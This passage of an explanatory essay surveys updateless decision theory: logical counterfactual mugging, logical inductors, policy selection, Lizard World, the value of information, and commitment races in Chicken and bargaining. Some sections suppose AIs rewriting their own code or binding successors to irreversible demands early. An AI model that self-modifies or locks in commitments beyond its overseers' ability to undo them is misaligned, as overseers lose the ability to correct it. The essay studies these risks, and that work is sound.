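But it only works if Omega might have asked about something else. In the discussion of the 2012 post, its author imagined an Omega designed to use only the millionth digit of pi. You are then unsure only about the digit itself. In the more recent essay *coherent care*, Demski still considers it a real drawback of UDT that someone has to supply the prior, and asks which mathematical truths the prior should include.

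### A model with short, medium and long proofs

Some participants in these discussions have tried to make the problem precise by comparing proof lengths. To decide what an agent would do in an impossible case, Omega could accept whichever answer has the shorter proof. Suppose someone can prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays" just by examining the agent, but the only proof of "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" requires calculating the digit and finding that it is odd. Omega should then count the agent as a payer. This method works only if the digit is harder to work out than the agent's behavior.

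A comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* turns this idea into a small computer model. The agent can search through short proofs, and the predictor can search through medium-length ones. Medium-length proofs are long enough to simulate the agent completely, and the agent has a short proof of this. Only a long proof can establish whether the digit is odd or even.

For each act, the agent looks for a short proof of how much it would get in the losing branch and in the reward branch. It adds the two amounts and takes the act with the highest total it has found. In the reward branch, the predictor hands over $10,000 if it has a medium proof that the agent pays when the digit is even. The agent's choice follows in five steps:

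1. If the agent pays, the predictor can prove this by simulating it. The agent therefore gets −$100 in the losing branch and $10,000 in the reward branch, a total of $9,900, and it can find a short proof of this.
2. The agent will refuse only if it finds a proof that refusing has a higher total. Refusing costs nothing in the losing branch, so it would have to bring in the $10,000 in the reward branch.
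3. That requires a medium proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays".
4. But if the agent refuses, the predictor can also prove that it refuses. Together, the two proofs show that the digit is not even.
5. They would therefore make up a medium proof of whether the digit is odd or even, which the model rules out. So the agent finds no better total for refusing, and it pays.

The model's author nevertheless considers the result flawed, because the agent doesn't know that the digit is hard to calculate. As far as it can tell, there might be a medium proof that the digit is odd. The condition in "if the digit is even, the agent pays" would then be provably false, so the whole statement would be provable whatever the agent does, and the predictor would reward everyone. To rule this out, the agent would have to show that medium proofs never lead to a contradiction, which it can't do with short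 proofs.

The agent therefore never works out that refusing is worth $0. It pays because $9,900 is the only total it has found. By the same reasoning, it would apparently pay even if Omega asked for $20,000 and offered $10,000, because it would have nothing to compare with the total of −$10,000 for paying.

### Choosing a policy early

An agent that works with probabilities instead of proofs might avoid this flaw. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, presents a method for assigning such probabilities, called the logical inductor. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it, the algorithm gives every statement of arithmetic a price each day, as if it were a stock, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. The prices must not allow any trader with limited computing power to make unlimited profits at limited risk. The price of "the trillionth digit of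 pi is even" should settle near 0.5 and stay there until it becomes feasible to calculate the digit.

Someone replying to the proof model asked why an inductor couldn't become confident that a digit is hard to calculate, based on experience with similar digits or on cryptographic assumptions. If it couldn't, the agent would be right to allow for a predictor that calculates the digit. The model's author agreed that this might work and proposed a design in which the agent runs an inductor for a short, fixed time, uses its probabilities to choose a successor program, and then runs that program. The successor would pay in Omega's game and calculate the digit for an ordinary bet.

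An inductor's early probabilities can be very poor, so the agent may choose a terrible successor. If the agent waits for better probabilities, the inductor may learn the digit, and the agent will then choose a successor that refuses to pay.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a 2017 post, works out a more formal version. The agent runs the inductor briefly, picks a policy, and lets that policy use the inductor's later, better probabilities. The agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the brief first run. To make it pay over easier digits too, you have to shorten the first run, so the agent chooses its policy while it still takes stranger possibilities seriously. The post calls the method a dirty trick because it includes no rule for how long the first run should be. A commenter proposed using an even earlier stage to choose how to use the first run, but someone would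 then have to choose the length of that stage.

Another comment on the post points out that an agent who ignores too much may hand over control to beings we don't think exist, while one who ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

Researchers have more recently looked for a reason to use some information and ignore the rest. An agent that is still doing its mathematics has a prior that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call "terrible" in *Understanding Trust*. They use a version of counterfactual mugging to show how such an agent should behave. Omega has a biased coin and shows you several trial tosses before the one that counts. If that toss lands tails, Omega asks you for $10, and if it lands heads, Omega offers you $100. You start out considering every degree of bias equally likely.

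Whether you should use the trial tosses depends on what Omega predicts. If it predicts how you would respond to the tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of tails is below 10/11. If it considers every set of trial tosses you might have seen, and rewards you with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, you should ignore the tosses and pay. An updateless agent therefore uses the evidence it saw when Omega's prediction is based on that evidence, and otherwise relies on its prior.

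If the same holds for mathematics, you should use what you know about primes when Omega assumes that knowledge in making its prediction. This would give you a reason to draw the line in a particular place, at least if you know how Omega predicts. But Demski and colleagues can't yet state the rule for mathematics, because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by calculating. They suggest treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation. A logical inductor can't assign a probability to a description that long, so they adopt an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat. They only conjecture that the remaining problems can be solved.

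In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth doubts that an agent should be bound by its early mathematical beliefs, because one early mistake about mathematics might make it follow a stupid strategy forever. (If Omega came back every week about the same digit, it could also collect $100 from such an agent each time.) Wyeth says he would not build a robot that way, but he allows that someone may find a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is well informed.

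Jesse Clifton suggests using your current beliefs to estimate what you ought to have wanted. On this view, if you think an ideal agent would be updateless, you should act on your best guess about what such an agent would conclude from your prior if it could do all the necessary calculations. The guess would also cover how to respond to new mathematical knowledge. This avoids relying on an early and confused stage of your own thinking, but Clifton admits that it is very unclear how to form such guesses.

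### Updating on calculations but not on observations

Several people on LessWrong favor a compromise, in which an agent ignores its observations when it evaluates policies but uses everything it has calculated. This agent pays Omega in the original problem, because it learned how the coin landed by observation. It refuses if Omega's request depends on a digit that the agent has calculated for itself.

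With this rule, nobody has to decide how many facts about primes the agent should ignore, and a mathematical mistake does no lasting harm once the agent has corrected it. One supporter adds that the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and that it can still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that occur in real life. The supporter accepts that the agent would do badly in a world full of logical muggings, but sees no reason to expect one. If such muggings turned out to be common, the agent could build another agent that pays.

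The claim about thinking clearly has an exception. Suppose the agent expects Omega to ask about the trillionth digit of pi. If she never calculates it, she gives odd and even equal weight even after Omega tells her the digit is even, because she doesn't update on observations, and Omega's statement is one. So she pays. If she calculates the digit and finds that it is even, she refuses, and an Omega that foresees this won't reward her in the other branch. She therefore has a reason not to calculate the digit. A fully updateless agent has no such reason, because she would pay either way.

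Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on a logically updateless decision theory, makes two objections to the compromise. The first is that the boundary between calculating and observing is unclear. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that we can't sharply separate truths of logic and meaning from truths we learn by experience. If you read a digit of pi off a calculator's screen, you could call this either an observation or a calculation. A comment on the 2012 post gives another example, a safe that you can open only by solving a mathematical problem. Your uncertainty about its contents feels just like your uncertainty about the solution.

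The supporter replied that a designer can specify which of the agent's inputs are observations and treat everything it works out internally as calculation. Another commenter suggested asking instead whether unlimited computing power would remove the uncertainty. The two tests give different results for the calculator, because you observed the digit according to the first test, but your uncertainty about it was logical according to the second. So agents can draw a boundary, but they might draw it in different places. Soto grants for the sake of argument that advanced agents would all draw the same one.

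Soto's second objection is that other agents may not adopt the compromise. If he were sure that everyone else would give up the advantages of ignoring their own calculations, he would too. But some agents may commit before they have thought much, hoping to get a better deal. The supporter didn't see why this was a problem for an agent that follows the compromise, and asked for a bargaining case in which being updateless about mathematics is clearly useful. Soto had said that some bargaining situations are equivalent to counterfactual mugging, but he didn't work through an example in reply.

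He also doubted that building another agent would make up for the losses. The original agent would have to decide what to build before it had done much thinking, so it might choose badly, just as it could if it picked a policy after running an inductor too briefly. The supporter replied that this was only meant to help in some situations, and was prepared to lose some value in the others.

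## When a fixed prior prevents learning

An updateless agent who pays Omega once loses $100. If Omega returns repeatedly, she can keep losing money forever, and nothing she observes will give her a reason to stop.

### The same toss every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* starts with an ordinary counterfactual mugging, in which you pay Omega $100 after a coin lands tails. A week later Omega asks for another $100 and says it is still using last week's toss. In the third week you ask how long this will go on, and Omega says forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated what you would do after tails and given you $10,000 for every week in which the simulated you paid.

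An updateless agent still gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, so paying is worth the same $4,950 in the thousandth week as in the first. Demski assumes that the agent values later money slightly less, since otherwise the total would be infinite. If each week's money is worth a fraction δ of the previous week's, paying forever is worth $4,950/(1 − δ), or $4.95 million if δ is 0.999. Refusing forever is worth $0, and paying in only some weeks is worth an amount between these two.

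The results are very different if Omega tosses a new coin each week:

| Weeks | One toss, tails: total paid | One toss, heads: total she would have received | New toss each week: average net gain | New toss each week: chance of no reward so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10,000 | $4,950 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $49,500 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $495,000 | Less than 1 in 10³⁰ |

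If the coin is tossed anew each time, an agent who pays will almost certainly receive a reward within a few weeks, and one reward covers 100 payments. Even an updateful agent may pay to protect her later rewards. If a single toss decides every round, she has no such reason, because every later reward required heads and she already knows the coin landed tails.

Demski suspects that by the hundredth week you may feel foolish for giving up so much for a world that never existed. He suggests that anyone who would still happily pay imagine the same game with a logical coin. One reader said he would pay every time if the game used a coin flip, but was inclined never to pay if it used a digit of pi.

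Other readers thought the repetition made no difference. One compared the game to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Another pointed out that you learn nothing relevant as the weeks pass. These are good objections, because if you would accept the whole series of payments as one bet before the toss, paying in installments shouldn't change your decision. Demski conceded that the example mainly appeals to people who already share his intuition.

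The agent's prior is also accurate in this game, because the coin really was fair. To see what is wrong with never updating, we need a case where the prior gives weight to something false.

### Lizard World

Paying Omega is the better policy if the agent's prior matches the story, but Demski asks how she could have acquired such a prior. A more realistic agent has lived for some time and learned about coins, money and Omega, so her prior must also have allowed for worlds where these things are different.

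Suppose her prior gave a 50% chance to Earth and a 50% chance to Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behavior for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy matches what an updateful theory recommends. They make an exception for their own offer, since changing your behavior on Earth to earn a reward in Lizard World is itself a kind of updateless reasoning. The agent turns out to be on Earth, where Omega asks her for $100.

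Let q be the prior weight of Lizard World and L the lizards' reward in dollars. If she would meet Omega just once on Earth, a policy of paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth q × L. She should refuse if

L > $4,950 × (1 − q)/q.

| Prior weight of Lizard World | Reward above which she refuses Omega |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $4,950 |
| 1 in 10 | $44,550 |
| 1 in 100 | $490,050 |
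| 1 in a million | About $4.95 billion |

The lizards resemble Nomega, the predictor that rewards people for refusing Omega, but they reward a whole way of deciding instead of one answer. They could also reward something else entirely, such as walking backward on Earth. If the reward were large enough, an updateless agent would walk backward all her life, even though she knew that she was on Earth and would never meet a lizard. An updateful agent would ignore the lizards as soon as she learned where she was.

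A prior that gives no weight to such worlds might avoid this, but it would also prevent an agent from ever learning that she is in one, because conditioning on evidence can't raise a probability of zero. An agent who doesn't know in advance what the world is like therefore needs a prior that gives some weight to a great many possibilities.

The best-known prior of this kind is Solomonoff's, which covers every world that a computer program can describe and halves a world's weight for each extra binary digit in its program. If the program for Lizard World is 20 digits longer than the program for Earth, Lizard World has about a millionth of Earth's weight, and a reward of about $5.2 billion would make the agent refuse. A program needs only a few more digits to specify a much larger reward, so the rewards can grow faster than the weights shrink. Limiting how much the agent can value any outcome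 would reduce this problem, but a Lizard World with a modest reward and a short enough program would still affect the agent's choices.

One commenter replied, as others had about Nomega, that worlds rewarding a behavior and worlds punishing it may cancel out. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case but doubted that everything would cancel out. If the two kinds of lizards offer $1 billion each, a difference of only 5 in a million between their prior weights is enough to change the answer to Omega. He still expects that other possible worlds will often influence the agent more than what she knows about her own world, unless someone designs a broad prior to avoid the problem.

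Another commenter asked why this is a special problem for UDT, since an updateful agent might also go without apples all her life because she thinks a god may reward her for it after death. Demski agreed that broad priors cause this problem too, but said that UDT has both problems and that Lizard World is the harder one to solve. The updateful agent keeps worrying about the god only because nothing she has seen rules him out, whereas the updateless agent obeys the lizards even after ruling them out.

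### When an updateless agent does learn

An updateless agent can still respond to what she observes, because her policy can prescribe different acts after different observations. In most everyday problems, the policy that is best according to her prior prescribes the same acts she would choose by updating. If she doesn't know whether it will rain, for example, her best policy is to take an umbrella when the forecast is bad and leave it at home when the forecast is good, and she can follow this policy without updating.

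In the discussion of his essay, Demski gave an example in which a small change determines whether this kind of learning succeeds. An AI using UDT doesn't know whether it should value puppies or rainbows, and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. It will receive evidence that settles the question. Filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are what matters, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are, because rainbows are easier to make.

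In the simple version, the AI's choice affects only the world it is in. In the other version, under the puppy hypothesis, puppies are valuable in both possible worlds, including the one where the AI finds evidence for rainbows. Under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows are likewise valuable in both worlds.

| Policy | Average value if only the AI's own world counts | Average value if both worlds count |
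|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what the evidence favors | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the simple version, the AI does best by following the evidence. When both worlds count, it does best by always making rainbows, even after it has learned that only puppies matter. Demski calls hypotheses "nosy neighbors" when they concern what happens in worlds other than their own.

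When asked whether a hypothesis like that makes sense, Demski thought it could, but said his argument doesn't depend on it. A broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning. UDT's choices therefore depend on how much of its prior consists of worlds where results are affected by what the agent would do elsewhere.

### Two conditions for learning

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes two definitions of learning for an updateless agent. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ the probabilities she would have after conditioning on her first n observations.

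**Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time tₙ after which all her decisions are best by Pₙ.

**Eventual Learning:** at each time t, she follows UDT with P_f(t) as her prior, where f(t) keeps increasing without limit as t grows.

An agent who satisfies the first condition must eventually act optimally under P₀ and also under P₁, P₂ and all the later probabilities. This is possible only if the same acts are eventually optimal under all of them. In the weekly game, if the agent first observes that the coin landed tails, paying every week is optimal under P₀ but refusing every week is optimal under P₁, so no agent can satisfy Learning-UDT. UDT can meet the condition only if the prior limits how much an agent's acts in one branch matter in others.

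Eventual Learning requires the agent to take each observation into account sooner or later, though she may be updateless about recent ones. For example, suppose that in week t she decides using the beliefs she had in week f(t), where f(t) is t/10 rounded down. In the first nine weeks f(t) is 0, so she uses her original prior and pays Omega a total of $900. From the tenth week she takes the toss into account and refuses to pay.

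If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the same agent can keep paying, because her working prior never includes the result of the latest toss. She can also use what she learned in earlier weeks about whether Omega is honest. In the tenth week, she stops caring about the lizards if her first observation told her that she is on Earth.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on how fast she learns, which Demski's definitions don't specify. With f(t) = t, she takes everything into account immediately and is fully updateful, so she never pays. Demski wants learning to be slow enough that an agent who faces a new coin each time will learn to pay.

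Eventual Learning has a cost even in the weekly game. Judged before the toss, a policy of stopping after nine weeks gives up an expected $4,950 for every later week, ignoring discounting. An agent who could bind herself before the toss would therefore commit to keep paying. An imaginary opponent in Demski's essay objects more generally that UDT accepts a worse result in one branch only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning requires the agent to ignore that reason.

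Demski answers that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good. This reply is strong for Lizard World but weaker for the weekly game, where the prior is right about the coin. A rule based only on an observation's age can't distinguish the two cases, so it frees the agent from the lizards but also makes her give up a sound bet with Omega.

A reader similarly argued that you cannot get both the benefits of using a given piece of information and the benefits of ignoring it. Demski replied that an agent who faces many offers can accept some and refuse others, getting part of the gain from being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one branch. Both claims are true, but Demski's does not specify which offers the agent should accept.

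He doesn't put Eventual Learning forward as a requirement of rationality. His purpose is to show that UDT can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, although people who apply it to a decision problem assume that the agent has learned what problem she faces. He leaves open whether a prior can be broad enough to learn from and still make an ordinary UDT agent satisfy Learning-UDT. If so, he would like to know whether she could learn to choose well in a wide range of problems that includes counterfactual mugging. (He also considers whether bargaining between hypotheses could limit what one branch pays for another.)

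Demski compares the assumption that such a prior would need to one that is common in theories of learning by trial and error. An agent can't safely try everything if some mistakes are fatal, so these theories often assume that the world contains no such traps. Nobody believes this is strictly true, but the assumption is still useful, and one that limits how far one branch can depend on another might be useful in the same way. Such a limit might even hold automatically for an agent with finite computing power, which can believe in only a limited number of dependencies between branches at a time.

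Another proposal on LessWrong makes the idea more exact by comparing two quantities for each situation an agent might be in: the probability that she will be in it, and how much her act there would change the probabilities of events in other situations. Roughly, if the first is much larger, she should do what is best in her current situation. If the second is much larger, she may do better by choosing an act for its effects on other situations. By this measure, an agent outgrows foolish early commitments if, as time passes, the second quantity becomes negligible compared with the first in nearly all the situations she meets.

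In the proposal, the second quantity also has a natural limit. Suppose that each of several acts raises the chance of some event by 1 percentage point, whatever you do elsewhere. At most 100 acts can have this effect, since no probability can exceed 100%. The limit does not hold in a demanding world where the acts depend on one another, for instance one that rewards you only if you obey every time, so that a single lapse loses you the whole reward. So the limit applies only if we assume that the agent's acts contribute separately, which excludes the most demanding lizards from the start.

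### Why free information usually helps

Demski treats a failure to learn as a defect, and a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 supports the view that learning is valuable. It shows that an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before she chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces earlier versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

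Suppose you can bet on a horse that has a 50% chance of winning. You gain $1 if it wins and lose $1 if it doesn't, so the bet is worth nothing on average. Before you decide, you can hear a free tip that is right 80% of the time and predicts a win half the time. If you bet only when the tip is favorable, you expect to gain 0.5 × (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1) = $0.30.

To put the theorem generally, let a stand for an act, h for a state of the world, e for a possible result of the observation, and u(a, h) for the utility of act a in state h. Then

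Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h and e) × u(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ P(h) × u(a, h).

The left side is the expected utility of waiting for e and then choosing the best act given the result, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing the best act now. The act that is best now will still be available after every result, so waiting can't lower expected utility. Waiting raises expected utility if some result would lead you to a better act.

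The proof depends on several assumptions. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that you have to be certain you will condition on the information. Otherwise you may have good reason to refuse it even when it is free and relevant. Ahmed and Salow state another assumption in *Don't Look Now*, that making the observation doesn't affect any event on which the success of your acts depends.

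Predictors can violate this second assumption. Suppose Omega has tossed its coin and made its prediction, and lets an EDT agent choose whether to look at the coin before she decides. If she doesn't look, she can hand over $100 in an envelope that Omega will open only if the coin landed tails. She will do so, since handing it over is evidence that Omega predicted it, and she expects $4,950. If she looks, she will refuse to pay after tails. Omega will have predicted this too, so she expects $0. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $4,950 to avoid a free look at the coin.

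Good's formula gives the wrong answer here because it treats u(a, h) as fixed, as if your choice after tails could not affect what you receive after heads. But Omega's payment after heads depends on what you would do after tails.

Ahmed and Salow use counterexamples to "look before you leap" that don't involve predictors, and recommend a safer principle. They say you should make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. You then choose from all the rules that assign an act to each answer. Some of these rules assign the same act to every answer, which amounts to choosing one of your original options, so the best rule can't be worse than the best original option.

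An updateless agent already chooses this way. She can follow the policy of paying after tails, which is worth $4,950, whether or not she looks at Omega's coin, so the free look neither helps nor hurts her.

### Yudkowsky and Soto on avoiding information

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that every agent has to trade the benefits of learning against the benefits of being updateless. In his example of a logical coin, Omega might ask you about the trillionth digit of pi. You then have a reason not to let your choices depend on that digit, but knowing it could help you elsewhere, perhaps on a quiz show.

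If the quiz show were the only place you would ever need the digit, you could plan to calculate it during the show and forget it afterwards. But Soto argues that you usually can't foresee all the situations where a piece of information will help or harm you. You also can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because a predictor can exploit that decision if it depends on everything you have learned. If it doesn't, you have in effect decided in advance.

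Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent would be afraid of information. On his view, learning is just reacting to new information as one's past self would want in that branch. An agent who does this has no need to stay ignorant, because she can learn more and still follow the policy she would have chosen earlier. He allowed one exception, for another agent that specifically punishes people for having learned something. That agent would have to lose something by punishing them, since otherwise it would have an ordinary motive for the punishment.

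Soto agreed with this description and said he had exaggerated when he wrote of agents being scared to learn, but he thought the trade-off remained. An updateless agent still has to use her prior to decide which information her later acts will depend on, and how, before she has the information that would help her decide well. If acting on some fact seems likely to let others exploit her, her policy will be to ignore that fact, even if this later turns out to be a disastrous mistake.

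He also saw no rule for making this choice that works whatever the agent believes. Two updateless agents with different priors may ignore different facts and fail to cooperate, and some may rush to commit themselves before others do. Soto said he shares the intuition that the right policy is the one that is best ex ante. But he thinks updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complicated environments, because they may be stuck with bad priors.

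It is also hard in practice for an agent to plan a reaction to everything she might learn, because she has to compare an enormous number of policies. If she makes five yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two acts, there are 32 possible sets of observations and more than 4 billion policies. With ten observations, the number of policies has over 300 digits. In ordinary problems she can avoid comparing them all by working out the best act for each set of observations separately. She can't count on this shortcut when her acts in one branch affect what she gets in another.

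Yudkowsky is right that information does not harm an ideal updateless agent as judged by her own prior, but this doesn't protect her if that prior is bad. The woman who walks backward to please the lizards has learned that she is on Earth, and she reacts exactly as her past self would want. Soto objects that her past self was in a poor position to decide.

### Committing with what you know now

Evidence tends to correct a bad prior in agents who update on it, but an updateless agent goes on choosing by the prior she started with. Reasonable people with different opinions usually come to agree as they learn more. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth says he finds this a convincing answer to worries about bad priors for ordinary Bayesian agents, who update by conditioning. He thinks UDT takes a reasonable wish for consistency so far that it conflicts with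 learning.

Wyeth also asks how far back the prior should go. As he understands it, the strongest version of UDT uses a prior from before the agent existed, in case someone deciding whether to create the agent considered how it would make decisions. That prior would contain no knowledge except perhaps what pure reason can establish. Wyeth doubts that any prior is safe to use this way unless it already contains nearly perfect knowledge of our universe.

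As an alternative, Wyeth suggests an EDT agent that uses everything it currently knows to decide which policies to commit to. This agent would do well in problems like Newcomb's if it saw them coming, which he thinks is all we can reasonably ask. It would also ignore the lizards if it knew it was on Earth before it committed to anything. If it first heard of Omega's weekly game after the coin had landed tails, it would refuse to pay from the start. But if it heard of the game before the toss, it would commit to paying every week, and if the coin landed tails it would lose $100 a week forever, as a UDT agent would.

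The proposal therefore protects an agent from its early ignorance only if the agent doesn't commit itself too soon. Wyeth acknowledges that an agent with unlimited power to modify itself might start doing so as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing. He hopes it would need to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to change itself, and would know more by then. He still thinks it is unsafe to let a new agent modify itself unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.

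## When other agents respond to the commitment

In Nesov's case, Omega pays by a fixed rule and has no stake in what you do. Most agents who can predict your behavior have their own aims, and they decide how to treat you partly by working out how you would react. An agent who ignores some of what she learns can then be safer than one who uses all of it, because nobody gains by threatening someone who won't give in. But if the other side is equally stubborn, both can end up much worse off.

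### Threats against someone who gives way

Derek Parfit described a simple case in 1984. You share a desert island with a man who always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and neither of you can hide your dispositions from the other. If you always do what is best for you at the time, he can make you work for him by threatening to set off the bomb. If you became someone who ignores threats, he would stop making them, because he would have to carry them out and die himself.

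Parfit then supposes that the man forgets about the change for a moment. He threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut, you refuse, and he does it. Parfit thinks it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut. An updateless agent would disagree about the coconut. If such a lapse was unlikely enough when she compared the policies, the best policy included refusing, just as it includes paying Omega.

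Stuart Armstrong argues instead that a predictor who acts on what you would have done is another player in a game, and that you can always describe its behavior as a best response to yours. In one of his examples, a criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay wastes the criminal's effort and attracts the police, so he first predicts whether the company would pay and leaves it alone if it wouldn't. He might still predict wrongly once in a trillion trillion cases, and a company with a policy of refusing would then lose its data to save $100.

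Armstrong sees this loss as a consequence of following a policy that works in all the other cases, and notes that players in ordinary games often accept a loss in one branch for gains in others. He means this to apply to counterfactual mugging too. In his view, we can't decide whether to judge the policy or the branch by appealing to the word "rational".

This makes the losing branch less mysterious, but the company's policy protects it only because the criminal loses something by attacking a company that refuses. Otherwise, he would have no reason to spare anyone. Armstrong added this loss to an older puzzle about a predictor who plants a bomb.

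### Chicken against a predictor

To see how much firmness is worth, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, use the game of Chicken. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. In this version a predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before she makes her own. The predictor knows Alice's policy and makes the move that is best for itself given that policy. Alice's payoffs are as follows:

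| | Alice swerves | Alice dares |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor swerves | A loss of less than 1 | 0 |
| Predictor dares | −1 | −10 |

If the predictor has already dared, Alice does better to swerve and lose 1 than to crash and lose 10. But what the predictor does depends on how she would respond at that point:

| Alice's move if it swerves | Alice's move if it dares | What the predictor does | Alice's payoff |
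|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Swerve | Dares | −1 |
| Dare | Swerve | Dares | −1 |
| Swerve | Dare | Swerves | A loss of less than 1 |
| Dare | Dare | Swerves | 0 |

Always daring is her best policy. It costs her nothing, because the predictor swerves and she never has to crash.

Macé and colleagues then add a second type of predictor, which they call crazy because it dares whatever Alice's policy is. It need not be irrational. It might prefer a crash to giving way, or it might have committed itself earlier because of an idea of fairness that Alice has never considered. Let p be her prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Her two main policies are then worth

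always dare: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

swerve if it dares: (1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−1) = −1.

With the second policy, she loses 1 against either type, since a normal predictor that expects her to swerve will dare. So always daring is better only if p is below 1/10.

This is the same kind of bargain as counterfactual mugging. When the predictor dares, Alice is in the losing branch, where being firm leads to a crash and leaves her 9 worse off than swerving would. When a normal predictor swerves, she is in the reward branch, where being firm has gained her 1. Being firm is a good bet if (1 − p) × 1 > p × 9, which again gives p < 1/10. An updateful Alice would swerve after a dare whatever p was, so every normal predictor would dare.

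Whether always daring is a good policy depends on how common crazy predictors are. If 1 in 100 is crazy, always daring loses an average of 0.1. If half are crazy, it loses an average of 5, five times as much as giving way. If Alice thinks p is 1% when it is really 50%, she will choose to dare, and she won't change her mind even when she sees the other car coming straight at her. If she lost 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, she should always dare only if p were below 1 in 1,000.

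Alice may have an option between complete firmness and always giving way. One reader of Soto's essay on updatelessness suggested that if the other driver has committed to going straight, you should go straight too, just often enough to make him regret it. Suppose the normal predictor's payoffs mirror Alice's, and it knows how likely she is to dare but can't foresee whether she will. If she answers a dare by daring slightly more than 10% of the time, the predictor expects to lose slightly more than 1 by daring, so it swerves. Against a crazy predictor she loses about 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Her policy is then worth about −1.9p, which is better than always giving way if p is below about 53%.

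### Races to commit

Alice's opponent can respond to her policy, but she can't influence the opponent by committing sooner. If both sides can commit and learn about each other, each has a reason to commit first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to threats they believe. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

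An agent moves "first" here if she commits before she has learned or worked out what the other will do, regardless of who commits earlier in time. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents of this kind have a strong incentive to do it early.

Committing is risky when both sides do it before either has learned what the other is doing. Two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment will crash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that they add up to 120%.

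This can happen even if neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard proposals for dividing the gains from an agreement. Suppose two parties have $100 to divide, they get nothing if they disagree, and the second can't use more than $50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets $66.67 and the second $33.33. If each has committed to the solution that favors it, their demands total $116.67.

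Agents as a group would do better to learn more before committing, but each gains by committing a little before the others, so they may commit while they know too little to do it well. Kokotajlo does not predict that this will usually end in disaster, and says he is not certain that it is a big problem. He once resolved to be updateless and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

*The Commitment Races problem* also answers the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. People usually can't make unbreakable commitments, but an AI might by changing its own code. Worry about reputation also restrains people less when a single threat is devastating, because they may not need to make another.

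One reader pointed out that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. If you play Chicken in a blindfold, your opponent gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is much like a commitment, since you choose to act on your prior and hope your opponent will notice and adjust. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel, but each still has to guess whether to swerve.

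### Learning against strategic strength

Soto thinks these races come from the same trade-off between learning and being updateless that he sees with logical coins. A driver who sees the other's move and does the opposite never crashes, but anyone who knows this about her will refuse to swerve. If she commits to ignoring the other driver's move, he can't use it to control her, but she loses her protection against a crash.

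The trade-off appears before anyone has moved, because a player can learn what her opponent will do by thinking about him. In a game of Chicken, a player may notice that if she thinks any longer, she might conclude that the other driver will dare, and then feel obliged to swerve. Committing to dare now, while she has only a vague impression of him, can seem safer. If both players do this, each expecting the other to swerve, they crash.

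Soto compares such commitments to the bets of a gambler who maximizes his average winnings and so keeps risking nearly everything he has. He does extremely well in a few cases but goes broke in most, while a more cautious gambler survives. This suggests that agents who are willing to give way might last longer, but they might also lose most of what they have to bullies. Soto leaves open which effect is stronger.

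Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. His example is the ultimatum game, where one player demands part of $10 and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair. If someone demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average. A player who expects this has no reason to demand more than $5, however early he commits.

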